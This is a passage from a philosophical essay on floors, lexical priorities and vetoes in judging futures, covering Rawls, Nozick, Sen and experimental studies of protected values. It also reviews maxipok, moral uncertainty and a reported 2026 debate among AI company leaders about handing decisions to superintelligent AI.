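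Rawls accepted that both gaps existed. His revised defence, reprinted in *Political Liberalism* (1993), starts from an idea of citizens as free and equal people with two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. He gives the basic liberties priority because people need them to develop and use these powers. He also replaced "the most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme", so nobody has to measure the total amount of liberty.

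The two powers also help to settle conflicts. According to *What Are Basic Liberties?*, Rawls thought that a central use of the first is to judge whether a society's institutions and policies are just, and a central use of the second is to shape a plan of life. A liberty then matters more if people need it more for these purposes, so criticising a war deserves stronger protection than advertising soap. Laws against pollution no longer conflict with the basic liberties, because the freedom to pollute isn't on the list.

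This reply concedes much of Hart's first point. Rawls now says that the priority of liberty rests on a liberal conception of the person and not on rational self-interest alone. He also says he built the theory to fit the convictions of a modern democracy. Someone who doesn't share this conception, or who is judging a distant civilisation with other traditions, has less reason to accept the priority.

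### What an official may do in an emergency

A principle for institutions doesn't settle what an official should do when breaking an institution's rules might save the institution. Suppose a defence minister learns that a rival may be planning a coup that would end self-government for 20 years. She can prevent it by unlawfully seizing power herself. She intends to hold elections after two years, but she or her successor might keep power for the full 20 years.

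One option is to treat self-government as a goal, so that the minister should do whatever leaves people with the most of it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called a theory that aims to minimise rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He preferred to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. On his view, she may not violate people's rights, even to prevent more violations by someone else. Threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended, is a compromise in which the constraint holds only until the stakes pass some limit.

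If p is the chance of the rival's coup and q the chance that emergency rule doesn't end on time, then seizing power saves each citizen

20p − 2(1 − q) − 20q years of self-government, on average.

The table assumes that the constraint yields when this figure reaches 10 years.

| Chance of the rival's coup | Chance that emergency rule lasts 20 years | Average years saved | Goal | Constraint | Constraint with a limit |
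|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 4 | seize power | refuse | refuse |
| 90% | 0% | 16 | seize power | refuse | seize power |
| 90% | 50% | 7 | seize power | refuse | refuse |
| 30% | 50% | −5 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The second row is the hardest for Nozick's view, because if the minister refuses, each citizen loses an average of 18 years of self-government instead of two. Nozick would reply that there is no social being who gains on balance from such a trade, only separate people, and that the minister would be using some of them for the benefit of others. On his view, she may still expose the plot, arrest the plotters or ask parliament for emergency powers. He also left open whether constraints must hold when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror".

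Amartya Sen objected in 1982 that constraints of this kind can be too rigid even when little is at stake. In his example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper, Ali. His friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into another man's room to find out where Ali is. Most people think she should. Sen proposed that we count protecting rights among our goals, while still allowing that it can matter who violates them.

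A constraint with a limit gives plausible answers in both cases, but someone has to choose the limit. If the limit is 10 years, the minister must refuse at 9.9 and may seize power at 10.1, so small changes in her estimates can reverse the verdict. Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty, discussed earlier, have the same problem.

She may also misjudge her own case. Suppose only one in ten ministers who feel sure a coup is coming is right. The true value of p is then 10%, and seizing power saves nothing on average, even if every minister gives it up on time. People who treat self-government as a goal therefore have good reason to forbid unlawful seizures altogether, at least as a rule for officials.

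Rawls doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. He allows governments to limit liberties for the sake of other liberties, which sounds like pursuing a goal, but the resulting scheme has to protect every citizen equally. He would permit a government to suppress political speech only in a constitutional crisis so severe that free institutions could no longer work or protect themselves, and he thought the United States had never had one.

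### Liberty and disastrous need

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen asked why intense economic needs, which can be matters of life and death, should rank below personal liberties. If liberty has absolute priority, a government may not restrict it even slightly to prevent a famine. Sen accepted that liberty deserves more weight than an ordinary advantage such as income, but he rejected giving it absolute priority.

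Rawls has a partial reply, since he gives the basic liberties priority only in favourable conditions. In *Political Liberalism* he also allowed for a principle that takes priority over the liberties themselves. It requires a society to meet people's basic needs, such as food, at least as far as is necessary for them to understand and use their liberties.

Sen's own research provides another reply. He found that no major famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because journalists report shortages and governments that face elections have to respond. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while the state controlled the news. If giving up liberty makes disasters more likely, we will seldom have to choose between protecting liberty and preventing disaster.

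The problem could still arise in a rich democracy during a deadly epidemic. Suppose closing churches for a month would save 100,000 lives. A defender of the priority could say that a temporary ban on all large gatherings only regulates worship, as long as it treats every religion alike and leaves people free to believe and pray as they wish. That seems reasonable, but cancelling elections for ten years to save the same number of lives could not be defended as mere regulation.

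The defender might instead argue that death takes away every liberty, so protecting life is a way of protecting liberty. This avoids the objection but gives up most of liberty's priority, because governments could then restrict speech or voting whenever doing so saved enough lives, and saving lives is the usual reason for proposing such restrictions. Sen's objection stands in cases where a restriction would prevent a disaster and nothing else would.

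### Vetoes on outcomes and vetoes on paths

A veto on outcomes means that some futures cannot count as good. For example, if a good future must be self-governing, a rich and peaceful world under a permanent ruler is not a good future, however the ruler came to power. A veto on paths forbids some ways of reaching a future without changing how good that future is.

| | People govern themselves afterwards | A permanent ruler governs afterwards |
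|---|---|---|
| People get there lawfully | passes both vetoes | fails the veto on outcomes |
| Someone seizes power | fails the veto on paths | fails both vetoes |

Suppose lawful reform has a 30% chance of leading to a self-governing future worth 0.9 and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.3. Its expected value is 0.48. A coup could lead to the same two futures, but has a 50% chance of the good one, so its expected value is 0.60. A veto on paths forbids the coup, which gives up 0.12 of expected value. The good future is still worth 0.9, and reform may still lead to it.

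A veto on paths therefore doesn't make a view fussier in Forethought's sense, because just as many futures come close in value to the best one. But obeying the veto can change how likely people are to reach a good future. It lowers the chance if the forbidden paths were the more promising ones, and raises it if, for example, the veto forbids coups and coups usually end in tyranny.

MacAskill also separates the two questions. His essays on better futures are about outcomes, and he doesn't claim that people may use any means to bring about good ones. He leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process.

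### Can a bad history make a future worse?

If a future's value depends on how it came about, ruling out a path partly amounts to ruling out an outcome. Moorhouse has remarked that the value of a society at a given time might depend on its history. Nozick similarly claimed that two societies with identical distributions of property can differ in justice, because people in one acquired their property fairly and people in the other stole it. His claim is about justice, though, and a less just future isn't necessarily less valuable.

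A past wrong could lower a future's value in two ways. It might count once, as one bad event among all the others, in which case two years without self-government would make almost no difference to the value of a civilisation that lasted a million years. Or it might make every later year less valuable. In the example above, a lasting reduction of 10% would lower the coup's expected value from 0.60 to 0.54, still higher than reform's. A reduction of more than 20% would make reform the better choice.

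It is hard to believe that a wrong committed on the way to a future permanently reduces that future's value. Most existing states began with a conquest or a revolt, yet few people think that English lives today are worth less because William of Normandy seized the country in 1066. Perhaps an old wrong reduces value only while people still live under arrangements they never accepted. A group that seized power during the rise of advanced AI and divided up the resources of space could leave such arrangements in place for a very long time. But that future would be worse because its people lack a say in how they live, and a veto on outcomes already covers this.

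### Concentrating power to reach the best future

Someone who cared only about the chance of a great future might try to put all power in the hands of one wise group. Moorhouse considers it plausible that the strategy with the best chance of a great future could involve centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it decides well, with harmful results if they don't. (Whether people should aim at the best future at all is a separate question.)

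We have good reasons to avoid this strategy even without a veto on paths. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect that being right about morality helps a group win by force. MacAskill also thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, so committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. One of the promising ways he lists to improve the future is reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power.

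These arguments rely on the ruler being ignorant or badly chosen. They would be weaker if people could build a ruler wiser than any human and had good reason to trust it. The veto would then have to rest on the value of self-government itself.

### The 2026 dispute over self-government

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths. They compare this refusal to insisting on human drivers after self-driving cars have become safer.

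The same report quoted remarks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made earlier about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, and his view that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

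Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as rejecting any sacrifice of legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said that faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-government. Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

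Observers disagree about Amodei's position. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public.

Taken at their word, all three executives treat self-government as close to a veto condition. The remaining dispute is over which decisions it covers. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but not letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Rawls's list of basic liberties supports drawing the line in roughly the same place. The list includes voting but not driving, so a society could ban human drivers to save lives but couldn't abolish voting for the sake of better health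 or faster growth.

The line is less clear when people delegate many tasks, because delegating all of them might end self-government even though delegating any one would not. Castro also reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Citizens could then keep every political right and still be unable to judge what their government was doing.

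Some people defend handing government over to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with their values. On such a view, voting is mainly a way to get good decisions, and people no longer need it once something else makes better ones. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

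Rawls leaves some room for this view, since he counts self-government as one important value among others and allows that the political liberties may matter largely because they protect the other liberties. That reason for valuing them would be weaker if an AI protected speech and conscience more reliably than voters do. A defender of the veto could answer that voters can remove a bad government, while nobody could remove a superintelligent ruler if the tests of its values had missed a flaw. Rawls also held that secure and equal political liberties support citizens' self-respect, and a ruler can't replace that support simply by governing well.

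Voters might lawfully choose a handover, which would satisfy a veto on paths. Rawls would still reject it, because he considered the basic liberties inalienable and any agreement to give them up void, however voluntary. Hart's point about people who would trade political rights for prosperity counts against this strict rule when the trade is temporary, but it is much weaker when the trade is permanent, because most of the people the trade would bind haven't been born.

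Mowshowitz doubts that opponents of a handover have a workable alternative. He thinks every plan he knows of is worse or would fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, anyone who treats self-government as a veto condition should oppose building it, but none of the three executives does. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry has accepted the loss of human control without deciding that it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree only because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable".

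If self-government is a minimum for any good future, no future under AI rule is good, however well the AI governs. But if the veto forbids only an unlawful handover of power, a future under AI rule can still be good, and people may freely choose it.

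## Do people reason with floors and absolute priorities?

Many arguments so far rely on intuitions, such as the feeling that everyone should have enough or that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Philosophers usually consult their own intuitions, but researchers have also tested how other people judge such cases. In these experiments, most groups want to guarantee a minimum income. But few people rank options in a strict order, and many who call a value absolute make exceptions when the stakes or risks change.

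### Choosing a principle before knowing your place

Rawls predicted that people who didn't know their own position in society would make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the average. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested both predictions on groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group discussed how to distribute income and then voted by secret ballot. In most of the experiments, the members knew they would afterwards draw their income class at random.

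The students practised on examples like this one. The averages are a new calculation that assumes five equally large income classes.

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Harsanyi's rule selects the first distribution and Rawls's selects the fourth. A group could also maximise the average subject to a floor. With a floor of $13,000, that rule selects the third distribution, where the average is $400 lower than in the first but the poorest class gets $2,000 more. The fourth distribution would raise the lowest income by another $1,000 but lower the average by another $3,000.

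Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, 63 chose to maximise average income with a floor, 10 chose to maximise average income alone, and only one chose Rawls's principle. Few groups wanted to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Of the 83 groups that had to decide unanimously, 76 did so. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes.

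Later experiments had similar results. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) found that participants generally accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) reviewed experiments with real payments and report that maximising the average with a floor is the most popular choice.

This rule is close to Knight's reading of Frankfurt, on which inequality above the line doesn't matter but having more can still be better. One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants wanted everybody to have the essentials and added, "After that I don't really care." But the rule still ranks the distributions that meet the floor by their averages, so it isn't a pass/fail test.

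The popularity of an income floor also doesn't show that people give it absolute priority. Participants had to decide how high to set the floor, and they worried that a high one would discourage work. The average floor they chose was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw. A group that chooses a floor of $11,000 because $12,000 would cost too much is trading the income of the poorest against everyone else's.

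People might also choose a floor purely as insurance. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared it to insuring a house against fire. Anyone who might draw the lowest income has a selfish reason to rule out disaster, even if she sees nothing morally special about the minimum. This selfish motive doesn't undermine the test of Rawls's and Harsanyi's predictions, because both used choice under ignorance to make self-interest impartial. But it means that we can't infer from the votes whether a floor matters in itself. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that near-consensus isn't enough to give a principle ethical standing, and that it counts only to the extent that the experiment made people reason impartially.

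### One consideration at a time

A lexical ranking is much stricter than a floor, but the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006 that people choose between gambles almost lexically, moving to the next consideration only when the gambles nearly tie on the current one. According to their "priority heuristic", people first compare the worst outcomes. If these differ by less than about a tenth of the top prize, people compare probabilities, and if those are also close, they compare the best outcomes.

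Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, tested whether people give the worst outcome absolute priority. If they do, and the worst outcome settles one choice, it should settle every other choice with the same difference in worst outcomes. In one study, 238 students faced each pair of gambles twice. Both times, 195 chose a 10% chance of $98, with $20 otherwise, over a 10% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. But 175 twice chose a 99% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, over a 10% chance of $22, with $20 otherwise. Both pairs included a gamble that guaranteed at least $20, and most students gave up that guarantee when the alternative was good enough.

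These students may have put the top prize or its probability first, so Birnbaum included similar pairs to test those features and compared the answers with 480 versions of the lexicographic model. Half of the students, 119, gave exactly the same answers both times. Of these, 96 fitted a model that weighs prizes and probabilities together, and only 15 fitted any lexicographic version.

Another study tested whether small considerations add up. Its 242 students chose between a risky gamble with some chance of $100 and a safer one with an even chance of $51. The table shows how many chose the safer gamble.

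| What the gambles paid otherwise | 90% chance of $100 | 10% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 from either | 11% | 33% |
| nothing from the risky one, $10 from the safer one | 22% | 79% |

Lowering the chance of winning $100 didn't persuade most students to choose the safer option, and neither did worsening the risky gamble's other outcome, but making both changes did. Ninety-nine students switched only when both changes were made. No version of the lexicographic model allows this, because in that model two changes that are each too small to decide a choice can't decide it together.

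Birnbaum also looked for the circular preferences that the priority heuristic predicts and found very few. This doesn't support the idea that people's ordinary preferences are intransitive, though choices between small gambles are very different from a long chain of cases running from torture to headaches.

All these choices involved modest sums of money. Someone who would trade a guaranteed $20 for a good chance of $100 might still refuse to sell her vote. Birnbaum's results are good evidence that people don't generally reason by strict ordering, but they don't show that people would trade away the things they care about most.

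### "No matter how great the benefits"

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. They proposed that these values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. Someone with such a rule may think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

If this is right, we can infer little about how to rank futures from a refusal to trade, since a rule against cutting down forests doesn't imply how bad a future without them would be. The evidence is mixed. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values objected especially strongly to harmful acts, as opposed to harmful omissions. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that such values were more often associated with a duty to act than with a prohibition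 on acting.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people stand by these refusals. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, and in 57% of the answers, students said the action was never acceptable, however great the benefits. The figure was 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river, but only 36% for buying clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour. I doubt that so many students would have let millions of people die to keep a river clean, so they probably weren't imagining benefits on that scale.

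The researchers then asked the students to imagine a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out. The students thought of one in about half the cases but withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals. A later experiment with 63 people separated the effect of the challenge from the effect of answering twice. Among participants who had to look for exceptions to half of the items, the share of refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed at about 46% on the rest. Thinking of exceptions weakened some refusals, but most survived, and participants didn't become more willing to compromise on other values.

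Changing the risk had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause deaths, stomach aches or extinctions. The table shows how often they approved it when its benefits were certain. The last column covers cases where the person also said that the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

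| Chance of harm | No absolute objection | Absolute objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with absolute objections were much more cautious, but they too became more willing to approve the wheat as the risk fell. Absolute objections were also less common when the benefit was greater, making up 30% of answers when the wheat would make American farming cheaper but 19% when it would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries. If no benefit could justify the harm, the size of the benefit shouldn't have made a difference.

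These people may have treated a one-in-10-million risk as no risk at all, like the doctor who ignores every possibility below some threshold. But the last experiment by Baron and Leshner, who call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers held the probability fixed and raised the number of harmful events from 1 to 125, people became less willing to accept the risk, even for values they had called absolute. A rule of ignoring improbable harms doesn't by itself predict this change.

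Other evidence makes them look more stable. In *The price of your soul*, participants could offer to change their answers about personal values in return for money. Most of the prices they set were as low as $1, but they refused to change many answers at any price. After 6 to 14 months, 96.4% of these "sacred" values were unchanged, and they were more stable than the values people were willing to sell. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can answer a question the same way every time and still change her mind when she thinks of a new case. Consistency over time is therefore weak evidence that people would still refuse after hearing an argument against their position.

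### Why some trades seem shameful

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) propose that people resist certain trades so fiercely because part of being loyal is refusing to make some comparisons. A parent who works out what price she would accept for her child has already failed as a parent, even if she decides not to sell.

To test this, they gave 228 people a story about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 1.5 if the director quickly chose to save the boy, but 3.4 if he made the same choice after long thought. Outrage averaged 5.7 if he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. In another version, the director had one liver for two dying boys. People were then less outraged if he thought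 for a long time, averaging 3.2, than if he chose quickly, averaging 4.4.

Outrage also depended on politics. In an earlier experiment with student activists, liberals, conservatives and socialists were angry at proposals to buy and sell votes, organs or adoption rights, but libertarians hardly minded. A philosopher's sense that a trade is unthinkable may therefore partly reflect the norms of her own circle.

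These findings are a reason to be cautious about the intuition that life and money can't be compared, since people might feel it even if a large enough sum could do more good than saving one life. But they don't show that the intuition is false, because people might also have come to condemn such comparisons because they correctly recognised that some things matter far more than money.

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they had found outrageous once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. In the hospital story, for example, better equipment and more doctors could save other patients. Someone who accepts the trade for that reason can still put life above money, because lives are now at stake on both sides. However, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that changes of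 wording had no effect on people with strong protected values but large effects on people with few such values.

### Testing refusals to trade happiness for suffering

None of these experiments measured how much happiness would make up for extreme suffering. The wheat study comes closest, because it compares a mild harm with a grave one. Absolute objections made up 11% of the answers when the wheat might give one eater in a million a stomach ache, and 29% when it might kill one in a million. More people objected absolutely when the possible harm was worse, but most did not, even when it was death.

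Someone who says that no amount of happiness could make up for a year of torture may simply be unable to imagine enough happiness, or may think it wrong to impose the torture. To distinguish these explanations from a belief that avoiding torture has strict priority, a survey could ask about an outcome that nobody causes and vary both the probability of the torture and the amount of happiness. Baron and Leshner suggest a similar method for other protected values, asking about small amounts of harm and extrapolating to larger ones.

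Suppose she would accept a one-in-10-million chance of a year of torture in return for one extra year of happiness. If she judges gambles by expected value, gives each outcome a single number, and assumes no diminishing returns, ten million happy years should be enough to make up for the torture. A believer in lexical priority would reject this extrapolation because it assumes the continuity that lexical views deny. But she would still have to explain why the small gamble is acceptable, perhaps by appealing to a threshold below which risks don't count. If she can't, her answers conflict, but the survey doesn't show whether she should refuse the gamble or accept that enough happiness could outweigh the torture.

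## Is it better to secure the minimum or aim for the best?

People can use a threshold to guide their choices without thinking that everything above it is equally good. A hiker who wants the best view may still plan her day around getting down before dark. Under Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, choices about the long-term future should similarly aim to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Humanity could survive without an OK outcome, for example if a permanent tyranny took over the world or an AI kept a few humans alive as we keep giant pandas.

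### When more safety makes the future worse

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that following maxipok can do harm. They imagine terrorists with advanced bioweapons posing a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favours creating the government despite this loss.

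MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with P₀ and K₀ for the situation without the action and P₁ and K₁ for the situation with it. Then

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part comes from preventing catastrophe and the second from changing the futures without one. If the future without the government would be worth 1, the first part is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government lowers expected value by 0.04. Maxipok counts only the first part. It would give the right answer here if the government removed a risk of more than 5%.

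### Do futures divide into good and bad?

Ignoring the second part does little harm if nearly every future is either almost worthless or close to some very high value, and we can't bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments that futures do divide this way.

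One argument for securing the minimum is that any civilisation above some level of decency will gradually approach the best one, so a future that starts with 1% of the possible value would end up with 90%. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A more subtle version is that people's selfish wants are easy to satisfy, so in a very rich world even a weak desire to do good could direct most spending. But people may be wrong about what is good, and spend their wealth on endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wants also have no limit, such as wanting to be the richest person in the world, which not everyone can be.

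The second argument relies on an upper limit on value, like the one behind easygoing views. The limit has to be low enough that most surviving futures come near it, but high enough that the present world doesn't. Even then, bads probably have no such limit, so futures would spread out along a long negative tail instead of gathering at two points.

According to the third argument, the best use of resources produces over a thousand times as much value as other likely uses do on average. Any future that didn't aim for it would then be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Some people have described moments of ecstasy worth years of ordinary life, but in informal polls people generally turn down a gamble with equal chances of death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

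Even if the third argument is right, different groups might divide up the future's resources. If a tenth goes to groups that use it in the best way and the rest produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 10% of the best possible one. Other divisions could give any figure from 0 to 100%.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the argument, replies that dividing the future among vast numbers of groups would make surviving futures more alike, because the differences between groups would average out. This holds if the groups are independent. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of using its share well. With ten equal groups, the standard deviation of the future's value is about 9.5 percentage points of the best possible value, and with ten thousand it is 0.3. But people may still be able to change the average, even when it is predictable. Raising each group's chance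 from 10% to 11% would add about 1 percentage point to the future's expected value, however many groups there were. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would add only about 0.1 points, because the future it saved would have an expected value of 10% of the best possible.

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules. He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, on which most of the arrangements that could become permanent and move us away from the best futures might leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent them.

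I think this is a good defence of the rule, but it makes an "OK outcome" much harder to reach. The rule was originally about avoiding extinction and tyranny. It now also covers avoiding a bad division of space or a mistaken law on digital minds, and people disagree far more about those. Another commenter points out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world without agreeing on which values should shape it. This advantage weakens as the rule covers more of these disputed issues.

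### A choice between two options

*No Easy Eutopia* describes a choice between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused one. A eutopia is a future with at least 90% of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia is the free, happy and peaceful world described earlier.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

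The calculations here are new, because the essay doesn't apply threshold rules to these options. If common-sense utopia is good enough, the safety-focused option has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold and the upside-focused option has a 70% chance. If only eutopia is good enough, the chances are 5% and 70%. Two people who want to maximise the chance of a good enough future can therefore make opposite choices if they set the threshold at different levels.

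If avoiding dystopia has lexical priority, the safety-focused option is better wherever the threshold is, because it carries no risk of dystopia. It can also be better without lexical priority. Suppose eutopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and dystopia −d. Even if common-sense utopia is worth nothing, the safety-focused option has an expected value of 0.05, while the other has 0.7 − 0.1d. The safety-focused option is then better whenever dystopia is more than 6.5 times as bad as eutopia is good.

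A strict veto on extreme suffering could lead to the opposite choice. If even eutopia and common-sense utopia would contain a few tortured lives, extinction is the only outcome the veto allows, and the upside-focused option makes extinction four times as likely. Ranking options by the expected number of tortured lives avoids this result if dystopia contains enough of them.

Maxipok doesn't give a single answer either. On a view without an upper limit on value, common-sense utopia might achieve only a ten-thousandth of what was possible. If it lasted for ever, it would be a drastic loss of potential and so an existential catastrophe, however pleasant it was to live in. People who hold this view and apply maxipok would choose the upside-focused option, while those who think common-sense utopia is nearly ideal would choose the safety-focused one.

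### Weighing rival moral views

Forethought asks what someone should do if she gives equal credence to three views. One sets no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be, another limits both, and the third limits only how good they can be. The first two columns of figures are Forethought's. The last two show each option's expected value and were newly calculated, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

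| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good and bad limited | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Only good limited | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

In each row, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The simplest way to combine the views is to average the rows. The safety-focused option then scores 0.53, and the upside-focused option scores about −333, far worse than extinction.

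But averaging assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. Forethought finds this implausible, because it makes the weight of a view depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been.

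A second method, variance normalisation, rescales the views so that value has the same variance on each across a fixed range of possible outcomes. No view then has higher stakes in general. Forethought reports that the two options score almost equally under this method, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

The third method compares the views in pairs. Every additional bad counts in full on both the unlimited view and the view that limits only good, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. This requires multiplying the first row by 10,000. Good futures seem to have the same value on the two limited views, so their rows stay as they are. Averaging gives about 167 for the safety-focused option and 1,667 for the upside-focused one. Forethought also finds the upside-focused option far more attractive on this method.

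Forethought draws no firm conclusion about which method is right. But it thinks the more plausible methods give the unlimited view more influence over choices between prospects better than extinction, so someone unsure whether to be fussy should often choose as a fussy person would. Even if a gamble is more valuable, it may be wrong to take, since there may be moral reasons not to impose such risks on other people.

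Someone may be sure that a threshold model is right but not know where the threshold is. Let q be her credence that common-sense utopia is good enough. The safety-focused option passes the threshold with probability 0.05 + 0.9q, which exceeds 70% when q is above about 72%. This comparison gives equal importance to passing a low threshold and passing a high one, so it has the same weakness as averaging the rows.

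### Keeping lexical views from taking over

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by your credence in that theory, then add up the results. Methods like this need a single finite number for each outcome, and lexical views don't supply one. If one theory treats any risk of dystopia as infinitely bad, a credence of 1% in that theory is enough to rule out the upside-focused option, whatever the others imply.

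MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary uncertainty creates the same problem. We can't be certain, for example, that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They expect the best solution for such cases to work for moral uncertainty too. That may be right, but one solution discussed earlier, ignoring tiny probabilities, would help very little with lexical views. Many thoughtful people give these views a credence of 10% or more, which is too high to ignore.

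Letting the infinite view decide doesn't always produce a decision either. You might have some credence in a view that puts freedom first and some in another that puts preventing torture first. On each view, the top priority is infinitely important, so when the views disagree, adding up the infinities doesn't tell you which to follow.

One solution is to keep a lexical view's strict ranking of options but limit its influence on the final choice. Suppose a view puts avoiding dystopia first, and we score dystopia at −1 and everything else at 0. The safety-focused option leads by 0.1 on this view, while the upside-focused option leads by 0.55 on the unlimited view. If these are the only two views, the safety-focused option wins only when your credence in the lexical view is above about 85%. Scoring dystopia at −10 would lower that figure to about 35%. The lexical view gives no basis for choosing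 a scale, because on that view no finite score represents how much dystopia matters.

We could avoid scales by letting each view vote. Two of Forethought's three views favour the safety-focused option, so it would win. But simple voting ignores how much is at stake, and a view with 51% of the credence would win every time. In the "moral parliament" proposed by Bostrom and Toby Ord, each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. Lexical views could do well in such a parliament. Delegates who put avoiding dystopia first would trade away almost every other vote for stronger safeguards against it, and the other delegates might gladly accept. The lexical delegates would always want more safeguards, but they would eventually run out of votes to trade. I find this the most promising approach considered here, although its results depend on which bargaining rules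 are chosen.

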